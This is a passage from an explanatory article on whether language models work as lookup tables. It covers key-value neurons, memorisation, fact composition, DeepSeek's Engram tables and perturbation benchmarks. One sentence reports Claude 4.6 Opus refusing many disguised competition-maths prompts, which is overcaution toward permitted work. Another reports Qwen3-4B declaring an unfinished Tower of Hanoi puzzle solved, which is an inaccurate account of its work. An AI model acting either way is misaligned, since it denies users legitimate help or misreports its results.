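where x is the vector at the current position and the sum runs over the layer's neurons. The key kᵢ is neuron i's incoming weights, and the value vᵢ is the vector it adds. If the key doesn't match x, f makes the neuron's contribution zero. One key might match texts that describe a period of time and end with "a", such as "they talked for a", and its value might favour "while" as the next word. Unlike the keys of an attention head, these keys are weights, so they can hold information from training.

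The model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each and was trained on Wikipedia articles. Geva and colleagues picked ten neurons per layer at random and found the 25 training passages that activated each one most. They asked graduate students to look for patterns shared by at least three passages. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the passages often ended with the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television programmes.

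The values looked less like stored answers. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens and compared the top-ranked token with the one that actually followed the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers, and the match rate reached only 3.5% in the upper layers. That is thousands of times better than chance, but a table of stored continuations would match nearly every time. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron. These neurons therefore fit the stored-rule version of the lookup-table claim better than the stored-answer version, since each responds to a pattern and many of them contribute to one prediction.

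The equation holds for every MLP layer, including those whose neurons rotate numbers around a circle, so it is not evidence that a layer stores facts. That depends on what the keys respond to. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that these units are almost as easy to interpret as the features that researchers extract by training a separate network.

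### Facts with no pattern

In *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain completely how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The model can do this for 1,500 athletes. By removing parts of the model, the team narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, but could not work out how those layers get from a name to a sport.

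In the fourth post, the team argues that there may have been little to find. The intermediate steps of an algorithm are meaningful when they represent something that many examples share and that helps to determine the answer, as the carry does in addition. A pure memorisation task has no such properties. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't help you name Donovan Mitchell's team. Anything a neuron represents along the way must then be either irrelevant, such as "the first name is George", or an arbitrary mixture of individual cases:

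activity of a neuron = 3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

Each neuron is then a small lookup table, and the network adds these tables together. The only full explanation of how it gets its answers is a list of all the entries.

You can describe any neuron as a lookup table, just as you can list any function on a finite set of inputs, but a neuron in an image classifier may also have a shorter description, such as "there is a vertical edge on the left". The argument is that pure memorisation has no shorter description. This follows from the definition of pure memorisation, so the argument's importance depends on how many real facts fit that definition, and many fit it only in part. For example, an athlete's last name alone predicts their sport better than chance. The team calls such cases "memorisation with rules of thumb" and compares them to English plurals, where adding "s"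 usually works but "children" has to be memorised.

The argument also considers each fact separately, but two arbitrary facts can together imply a third. If Dallas is in Texas and Houston is in Texas, the two cities are in the same state. That follows even if no training text mentions both cities.

### A table or a map

A network can store such connected facts in two ways, according to Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. In associative memory, each item u has an arbitrary vector e_u, and a separate matrix W stores the pairs:

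score of v after u = e_uᵀ W e_v, where W = Σ e_a e_bᵀ over all stored pairs (a, b)

If the vectors all have length one and are perpendicular to one another, the score is 1 for a stored pair and 0 for any other. The matrix is then a lookup table containing only the pairs in the training data.

Geometric memory, in its simplest form, needs no such matrix:

score of v after u = e_u · e_v

Here the model stores information in the positions of the vectors. Items a few links apart lie closer together than items many links apart, even if they never appeared together in training. Similarly, a map shows how far apart any two towns are, which a list of roads between neighbouring towns doesn't show directly.

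To find out which kind of memory networks develop, Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a "path-star" graph, in which several separate paths lead out from one centre. A small one with centre S might have three paths:

- S – A – B – C
- S – D – E – F
- S – G – H – I

The network learns each link separately and in both directions, so it sees B followed by C and also C followed by B. For some paths, it also learns to give the whole route from its endpoint. Given C, for example, it should answer S, A, B, C. The test uses an endpoint whose full route it has never seen, such as I, where the correct answer is S, G, H, I. The hard part is choosing G, because each later step only requires recalling one link. A network that used a table would have to look up H from I and then G from H before it could write G.

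The real graphs had up to 50,000 nodes, and the paths were up to ten steps long. In the strictest version, the network learned all the links and, for 75% of the paths, only the first step of the route. On the remaining paths, it chose the right first step with up to 100% accuracy, whereas guessing among n paths would succeed only one time in n.

This is hard to explain if the network's memory is a table. The number of possible chains of lookups grows exponentially with path length. A chain with one wrong step gives no better answer than a random chain, so small weight changes cannot gradually improve the answer. Networks did fail to learn to combine lookups when the researchers froze the vectors, which prevented a map from forming. With a map, the network only has to find the neighbour of S that lies closest to I, which takes one step. In the trained vectors, each endpoint did lie closer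 to the first node of its own path than to those of other paths.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four plausible reasons why a network would form a map, and none of them held up:

| Possible reason | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Learning routes requires a map | A map also forms when the network learns only single links |
| The network can't store a table | With its vectors frozen, the same network can store small graphs as a table |
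| A table takes longer to learn | On small graphs, a table forms in 2 training steps and a map in about 100 |
| A map is much more compact | For graphs like these, a table is at most about twice as complex |

The last row differs from grokking, where the general method needs much less weight than the stored answers. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a partial explanation in a simpler, two-layer network. Let A be a grid that records which nodes are linked. Raising A to the power ℓ gives the number of ℓ-step routes between any two nodes, and as ℓ grows, the broadest patterns in A increasingly dominate the result. The simple network keeps these broad patterns and drops the finer ones, so its vectors reflect long-range connections. It is still unclear why training has this effect, or why deeper networks form maps when they could also store tables.

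All this evidence comes from symbolic tasks with artificial graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that associative memory is enough to explain how transformers handle unconnected facts. They also suspect that a transformer's map is mixed with some table-like storage, since the simpler network's maps were tidier. Accuracy alone can't reveal this mixture because a network can also memorise perfectly with arbitrary codes, as *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026) points out.

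A related experiment suggests that facts may not have to be stored in the MLP layers. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on invented subjects, each with several attributes, comparable to a person's birthplace, occupation and language. Each subject's vector was roughly a sum of the vectors for its attributes, and the MLP selected the attribute needed to answer the question. The researchers then froze the MLP and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded a different set of facts. The network answered questions about the new facts without further training, so its MLP could not have been storing the old ones.

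This is evidence against the key-value reading, at least for that small network. But the network still stored its facts in something like a table, with one vector per subject holding the answers about that subject. Some developers now build extra tables of this kind into language models, as the next section describes.

### Two facts in a row

A stored fact is more useful if the model can combine it with others. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. This suggests that the model did not just recall the whole answer, which it could have stored if its training data contained a similar sentence.

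The researchers tested this account by suppressing one group of features at a time. Without the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. Without the features for saying a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

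If the model had stored only a single answer for the whole question, replacing Texas with California should not have produced California's capital. The model used the result of the first lookup as the key for the second. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps, so a correct answer to such a question doesn't show how much the shortcut and the two steps each contributed.

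To rule out shortcuts, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they had already learned. Models also often fail to combine two facts they have already learned. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of one to two billion parameters on 20 pairs of facts. The models recalled nearly every individual fact but correctly answered only about half of the questions that required combining two. A typical mistake was to stop after the first step, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

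In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison using facts from Wikidata, with questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They left out questions whose facts the model did not know individually, and switched off written reasoning. The table gives the results for large models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families.

| Facts to combine | Facts only in the weights | Facts stated in the prompt |
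|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% |
| 3 | not given here | at least 94% |
| 4 or more | at most 12% | falling, to 29% or less with six facts |

The prompts used invented names and included 16 misleading chains of facts, so the models could not rely on memory or on a topic's usual associations. The models could evidently combine two facts, but they struggled mainly when the facts had to come from their weights.

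The order of the layers may explain part of this difficulty. If Texas first appears in layer 20 but the capital of Texas is stored in layer 15, the model has already passed the layer it needs for the second lookup. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that models often retrieve the middle item correctly but do not use it in later layers.

Ravfogel and colleagues analysed this limitation mathematically. To answer in one pass, a network can store a table of all the facts in every layer and use one layer for each step. Or it can store the answers to all possible chains in each subject's vector, but 10 types of fact and three steps make 1,000 chains per subject. If the network writes down each intermediate answer, one layer is enough for a chain of any length, because it can reuse the same stored facts for each step.

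Another way to reuse the stored facts is to run the same layers more than once, as looped transformers do. Looping alone did not help in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026). Both a standard and a looped transformer failed almost all two-step questions whose middle item had not appeared in any two-step question during training. Zhang and Chen then designed three looped variants that feed the middle item into the second loop in the same form as an ordinary input token. Two of them answered these questions almost perfectly when trained only to predict the answers. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, they improved at first and then got worse, even though they could still recall both facts.

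The ability also appears late as models grow. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models the birth years of three people, told them that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when one of the second three was born. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right only about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. The strongest models of late 2026 can do much more. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra answers some newly written questions that require four or five steps, though it fails on others.

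These results are hard to compare with the success on path-star graphs, where every link is of the same kind, so closeness on the map is enough to find the answer. Austin, Houston and Texas might all be close to Dallas on a similar map, but only Austin is the state capital. To answer the question, a model has to follow particular relations in the right order.

### Stored but hard to reach

Models sometimes fail to produce a fact they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), from Google Research and the Technion, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

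A fact counted as encoded if the model, given the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appeared, could either complete the sentence or answer a question about it in more than half of its attempts at that task. A fact counted as known only if the model succeeded in more than half of its attempts at each of four questions without the Wikipedia text. Two asked for the fact in its original direction, such as where Oasis first played, and two asked in reverse, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk.

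GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without written reasoning, they failed the test for knowing a fact on 26% to 34% of them, and with it they failed on 11% to 12%. Across the models designed for reasoning, written reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most a fifth of those that were not encoded.

The gap between encoded and known facts depends partly on the definitions. A model has encoded a fact if it succeeds at either of two tasks, but knows it only if it succeeds at all four. The Wikipedia text might also help a model guess some answers, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. But the definitions don't explain why the gap was larger for some facts than for others. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited.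 It could directly recall 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group, but only 63.3% of those in the second.

If a model stored facts in a table with an entry for each exact question, its recall should depend on the wording of the question but not on how well known the fact is, once the entry exists. Calderon and colleagues found that fame mattered, while rewording a question had no significant effect. Reversing a question did have an effect. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But when the models could choose from several answers, reverse questions were no harder than the others, so the models must have stored something that linked the two items in both directions, unlike a table that can only be read in one.

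The results fit better with an associative memory that works by similarity. A short question about an obscure band provides fewer clues than the original passage. Written reasoning changes the query with each new sentence. It could also help in other ways, such as letting a model work out the answer from related facts. Calderon and colleagues consider this less likely to be the main reason, because each question required only one fact and reasoning helped much less with facts that were not encoded.

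A smaller clue can have a similar effect. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave models the first token of the correct answer to questions they had failed to answer. This recovered about 60% of the answers that written reasoning could also recover, but only 27% to 34% of the others. The first token makes guessing easier, which may explain some recoveries in both groups. But guessing alone doesn't explain why the clue worked about twice as often for facts the models could also reach by reasoning.

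## What happens when a real lookup table is built into a language model?

In an ordinary transformer, facts, narrow rules and general procedures may all share the same weights, so researchers can't remove the lookups and see what remains. In January 2026, Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University made this kind of experiment possible with Engram, a design that builds a separate lookup table into a transformer (*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*).

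### From a phrase to a row

Engram uses the last few tokens of the text to find entries in its table. Suppose a text ends in "Alexander the Great" and each word is one token. The model then takes four steps:

1. It converts each token to a standard form, so that "Great" and "great" count as the same token.
2. It takes the last two tokens, "the great", and the last three, "alexander the great". A hash function, which is a fixed formula that scrambles its input into a number, turns each phrase into a row number.
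3. It fetches those rows, joins them into one long vector and computes a key vector k and a value vector v from it.
4. It compares the key with h, the network's current vector at that position, to decide how much of the value to use.

The last step uses a gate, a number between 0 and 1:

gate = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = h·k/√d

Here d is the length of the vectors, and the model first rescales h and k to a standard size. If s is 2, the gate is 0.88 and most of the value gets through, but if s is −2, the gate is only 0.12. After a minor smoothing step, the model adds the result to its running vector, which the later layers then use. Since h contains information from earlier in the text, the same phrase can have a strong effect in one passage and almost none in another.

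The keys are exact strings of tokens, unlike the keys of ordinary MLP neurons, which respond to looser patterns. But Engram is not quite a strict lookup table, because there are far more possible phrases than rows. Unrelated phrases often share a row, and a phrase that never occurred in training still gets one. Engram uses eight hash functions for each phrase length, each with its own table, so that two phrases that share a row in one table rarely share one in the others.

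Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can keep the table in cheap memory and fetch the rows before the network uses them. In a test with a table of 100 billion parameters, this slowed the model by less than 3%.

### Swapping experts for table rows

Adding a table gives a model more parameters, which could improve it by themselves. Cheng and colleagues so compared two models with the same total of 26.7 billion parameters. Both were mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The baseline, MoE-27B, selected from 72 experts per layer. Engram-27B selected from 55, and the 5.7 billion parameters this freed went into the table. The two models used the same number of parameters per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

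| Type of task | Benchmark | MoE-27B | Engram-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Recalling obscure facts | PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Exam questions | MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| Mixed reasoning | BBH | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Science reasoning | ARC-Challenge | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| Reading | DROP | 55.7 | 59.0 |
| Programming | HumanEval | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 |

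The two tests of factual recall improved least, although one might expect a table of phrases to help most with facts. The baseline's experts had evidently stored facts almost as well as the table did.

In smaller models, with 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues also varied how many of the parameters that any one token leaves unused were in the table rather than in experts. Both sizes did best with about 20% to 25% of these parameters in the table. In the larger model, this lowered the average penalty −log p from 1.7248 with no table to 1.7109, which corresponds to about 1.4% more probability for the correct token. The advantage was gone with about 60% in the table.

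This result is evidence against a transformer being just a table of short phrases. If it were, replacing experts with a real table should do no harm at any ratio, and adding a table should bring little benefit beyond extra storage. The experts must do something that a table of two- and three-token phrases cannot. That might still be another kind of lookup, such as one that depends on the topic of a whole paragraph, so the result doesn't show that the experts carry out algorithms.

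Other developers have confirmed only part of the result. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, made similar comparisons at the Chinese company Meituan. Adding a table worked better than adding the same number of parameters as extra experts, but only when the model already had plenty of experts. They recommend putting no more than half of all parameters in the table.

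Alibaba's Qwen team also found, in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), that the penalty at a fixed total size was lowest when the table held 25% of the parameters. But benchmark scores did not clearly improve. MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.7 and BBH from 65.7 to 65.5. DeepSeek's gains in reasoning may therefore depend on details of its setup.

The table did help when the Qwen team added it without removing any experts, raising BBH from 53.4 to 57.6 and MATH from 32.5 to 37.3. Making the table four times larger lowered the penalty further, but MATH fell back to 35.3. Scores on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, rose with every increase in table size, from 66.9 without a table to 74.9 with the largest. Beyond a certain size, the extra rows seem to have added knowledge but not mathematical ability.

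A model can also learn not to use its table. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two models, built by a single researcher, that both closed their gates during training. Deleting the larger model's 1.77-billion-parameter table changed the penalty by less than 0.001. Vollmer also found that the training program had never run the intended optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, so the table may not have caused the failure.

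### Do early layers imitate a table?

A defender of the lookup-table view could reply that a table helps because ordinary transformers use their early layers to imitate one. Cheng and colleagues give much the same explanation, citing an example from earlier research in which a language model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first three layers, the activity at "Wales" represents only the country. In the next two it represents the title, and in the sixth it represents Diana. A table could supply some of this information in one step and leave more layers for harder work.

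Cheng and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. First, they converted the activity after each layer directly into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. Engram-27B's predictions approached their final form earlier than the baseline's did, and the difference was largest in the early layers. Second, they compared activity across the two models' layers and found that layer 5 of Engram-27B was most similar to roughly layer 12 of the baseline. Third, they put a single table at different depths in a 12-layer model. It worked best in layer 2, where the penalty was 1.770 compared with 1.808 without a table, and it helped less in deeper layers.

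The second result covers only activity at the last token of names, where a table of phrases should help most. It also doesn't show what the network does with the layers it saves. One possible benefit is that attention heads have more capacity for distant text. When the models had to find several items hidden in a long document, Engram-27B scored 97.0 and the baseline 84.2. An earlier version of Engram-27B also beat the baseline on this task, even though it was no better at predicting ordinary text.

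Evidence from other models is mixed. *Beyond N-gram* (2026), which tested a related design, also found that early layers tended to benefit more than later ones. Liu and colleagues found that the advantage of a table shrinks in deeper models, as you would expect if deeper models have spare layers. But the advantage may also shrink because their design adds the table's output only at the start of the network, and later signals can outweigh it.

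The strongest evidence against the explanation comes from the Qwen team, who also moved a table of fixed size between layers. The penalty was 1.585 without a table and 1.541 with one in either layer 2 or layer 25. The average benchmark score rose from 45.4 to 47.9 with the table in layer 2 and to 47.4 with it in layer 25. A table in layer 25 can't reduce the work of the first 24 layers, because they run before it. Early layers probably reconstruct some common phrases, but most of the benefit in this experiment must have come from something else, such as the extra storage.

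### Switching the table off

After training Engram-27B, Cheng and colleagues blocked the table's output and left the rest of the network unchanged. On factual benchmarks, the model kept between 29% (TriviaQA) and 44% of its original score. On reading tasks, where the answer is in the text provided, it kept 81% to 93%.

They did not draw conclusions about reasoning from this test because the network had never run without its table during training, and the sudden change could disrupt tasks that combine several abilities. The factual losses show where this network stored its facts, but they don't show that a model needs a table to store them. MoE-27B, which never had a table, did nearly as well on TriviaQA.

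DeepSeek has since built a much larger version into DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a September 2026 model. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 196 billion parameters in tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. The tables are in two layers and cover phrases of two, three and four tokens, with eight hash functions for each length, which makes 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 tables. Each table has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers, so together they hold about 196.6 billion, which agrees with the reported total. For each token, the model reads one row from every table, or 12,288 numbers. Phrases still have to share rows, because about 99,000 standardised tokens can form 9.8 billion pairs, or roughly 600 for every row in a two-token table, although most of these pairs never occur in real text.

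*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets every row of the table to zero in this model and in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose table has 51 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek, table on | DeepSeek, table off | Qwen, table on | Qwen, table off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 52.4 | 15.6 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| TriviaQA (general facts) | 82.8 | 68.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| NQ-open (questions from web searches) | 32.7 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
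| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 89.5 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

The DeepSeek model still gave well-formed answers to PopQA questions without its table, but most were wrong. It kept more than four fifths of its TriviaQA score, whereas Engram-27B kept less than a third. The larger model apparently stores many well-known facts outside the table and relies on it mainly for obscure ones.

The gates follow the same pattern. When the DeepSeek model processed "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one of its gates was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". When Chen and colleagues compressed the table to about one bit per number, the model's answer was Ellen Gilchrist instead of the correct one, Anthony Burgess.

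The gates depend on context as well as rarity. For the phrase "a good", the sum of the squared gates was 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason", although the model fetched the same row both times. The network therefore does more than pass on the row it fetches.

Changing the rows is a more precise test than erasing them all. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) altered 2,000 facts in Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Lite by editing only its table. The model then gave the new answer to 99.5% of the questions used for editing and to 97.0% of rephrased questions. Disabling the edits for one fact brought back the old answer in most cases, while disabling the same number of unrelated edits had no effect. The model could also use the new facts in questions that required several steps. When it wrote out its reasoning, it answered these questions nearly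 three times as accurately as models edited by the best competing method.

The success with rephrased questions took extra work because the table's rows correspond to strings of words, not facts. "The employer of Alex" and "the company where Alex works" end in different phrases, so they lead to different rows. Cai and colleagues therefore generated several wordings of each fact and edited the rows for all of them together. A simpler method that edited only the rows for the original wording worked on 99.0% of the original questions but only 59.1% of the rephrased ones. Even with the better method, half of the failures came from the roughly 2% of rephrased questions that used none of the rows edited for their fact.

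You would expect this sensitivity to wording from a real table, but in Calderon and colleagues' study of ordinary models, rewording had no significant effect on recall. The comparison is loose, because training data usually states a fact in many wordings, whereas an edit may cover only one.

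## What do failures on altered problems and solutions to open problems show?

Edits to a built-in table sometimes failed when a question was reworded. Many people look for the same weakness in ordinary language models by slightly changing a problem that a model can solve and checking whether it still gets the answer right. These tests don't require access to a model's internal activity, and they supply much of the evidence cited for the lookup-table view. The strongest behavioural evidence against that view dates from 2026, when models solved problems that nobody had solved before.

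### Parts of solved problems

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three kinds of multi-step problem: multiplying long numbers, working out from clues who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the highest sum without picking two adjacent ones. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew.

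The researchers treated each solution as a network of small calculations. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, you calculate 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6. Then you add the 6 to 7 × 4 = 28 to get 34, and write it in front of the 3 to get 343. After training on about 1.8 million products, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised, but it failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out solutions didn't fix this, and neither did a much longer training run, which cost $50,000 and produced no grokking.

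Dziri and colleagues then searched the training data for the partial calculations that each test problem required, and found them more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. They concluded that the models match parts of a new problem to parts of solved ones instead of applying a general procedure.

That conclusion is close to the stored-rule version of the lookup-table claim, but the correlation is weak support for it because the more common partial calculations may also be easier. And as with school addition, reusing parts doesn't rule out an algorithm. GPT-3's failure on larger numbers is better evidence that it had not learned a method that works at any length.

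Dziri and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect failure on long problems. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, and later steps don't correct the mistakes, then

chance that all n steps are right = (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 37%, and for 1,000 steps it is 0.004%. The same calculation applies to a person who knows the right method but occasionally miscopies a digit. Accuracy would therefore fall steeply on longer problems if a model carried out a correct method imperfectly, as well as if its method covered only short problems.

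### Changed names and numbers

A simpler test changes a problem's details but keeps its length the same. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers, making 5,000 questions. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions and versions with an irrelevant remark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models they tested.

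| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

A model that had stored the answers to the original questions would get almost none of the new ones right, because new numbers usually give a new answer. The second column of results is therefore strong evidence against the stored-answer version, although people often cite the paper to support it. Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasise that most models did slightly worse on the new questions than on the originals, and suspect that some originals had leaked into the training data. They acknowledge that the drop is not significant under a different statistical test that their critics prefer.

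The irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy much more. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both Llama 3 8B and o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Eight worked examples of the same question, with other numbers and no irrelevant remark, didn't help most of the models that were given them. The errors look like the result of a narrow rule, such as "subtract the items that the question sets apart", which works in many school problems because their writers seldom include a number for no reason.

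Newer models handle many such changes better. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests for four models. The two strongest, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did well despite rewording, typing errors and changes of layout. But all four did poorly when the question rested on an impossible premise, usually calculating an answer instead of objecting.

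Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, disguised problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, in 13 ways. In one version the words ran backwards, and in another the letters of two problems alternated. The prompt always explained how to undo the disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while five models with publicly available weights lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude 4.6 Opus also scored badly, but mainly because it refused many of the disguised prompts, and refusals are not evidence of how it does mathematics.

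Success on these disguised problems is also limited evidence, because Golikov and colleagues took them from the 2024 and 2025 competitions and left the numbers and answers unchanged. A model could in principle undo the disguise, recognise the problem and recall its answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues ruled this out by changing the numbers. In another test, reported in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), frontier models were less accurate on altered versions of competition problems than on the originals.

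### Puzzles that grow

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published the best-known study of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** Move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs, this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves.
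- **Checker Jumping:** Swap two rows of counters on a line by sliding and jumping forwards.
- **River Crossing:** Ferry actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent, unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles and used a program to check every move. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium size, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed almost every time. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs. Near that point they started to write fewer steps, even though they had room for more. The researchers included the solution method in the prompt for two of the puzzles, but this did not change where the models failed. They concluded that the models had not developed "generalizable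 reasoning capabilities" beyond certain levels of complexity.

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, raised several objections. The most damaging was that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, so the study had marked models wrong for failing to solve them. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these cases, but they point out that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

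Lawsen also argued that the models were running out of tokens. A puzzle with 12 discs takes 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens at about ten tokens per move, while one with 13 discs takes about 82,000, more than the limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs. Lawsen accepts that the token limit cannot explain failures at eight discs, where the list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models sometimes cut their answers short before reaching the limit, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". That explains an incomplete list but not an illegal move, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move often came early.

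In a small test, Lawsen asked models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and nearly all their programs worked. This test separates knowing a method from carrying out thousands of moves. But the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have recalled the program from their training data. The result fits Chollet's picture of a database of programs at least as well as it fits the view that the models reason.

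The collapse might be due only to accumulated slips. If a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time, the formula above gives a success rate of 86% with five discs, 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten. That drop looks much like a collapse, although the model uses the same correct method throughout.

The timing of the errors shows that this explanation is too simple. With eight discs, the first error typically came at about move 40, which suggests a slip rate of about one move in 40. At that rate, a model would solve the 31-move five-disc puzzle less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. So slips must become more common as the number of discs increases, perhaps because there is more to keep track of. DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed when it always picked the most probable token, so random choice of tokens was not the cause.

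*BeyondBench* (2025) reports that the small model Qwen3-4B, given the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven discs, listed 22 correct moves and then made an illegal one, putting disc 5 on top of disc 3. More illegal moves followed, and the output ended at move 63 with a statement that the puzzle was solved. Seven discs need at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six, so the model may have lost track of the puzzle's size as well as the position.

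The River Crossing failures are more consistent with a narrow rule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs but only about four in a River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. This is plausible, but the Tower of Hanoi also has a simple rule for choosing every move, whereas River Crossing requires trying out combinations of passengers.

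### What the pattern of errors can show

A single wrong answer could come from almost any method, so researchers need to compare errors across sizes, wordings and repeated attempts to find its cause.

| Possible cause | Pattern of errors to expect |
|---|---|
| The model's rule is too narrow | The same kind of problem fails on most attempts, even when it is short |
| The answer is too long | Answers stop early or run into a limit, while short ones remain correct |
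| The model slips while using a correct method | Different attempts fail in different places, and longer solutions fail more often |

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) made these comparisons in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Within a family, the task stays the same, but details such as names or layouts change. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every question, then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four of four attempts, which requires 16 correct answers.

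The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. By the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Each model solved at least one question in every family, so their failures don't mean they lacked the ability altogether.

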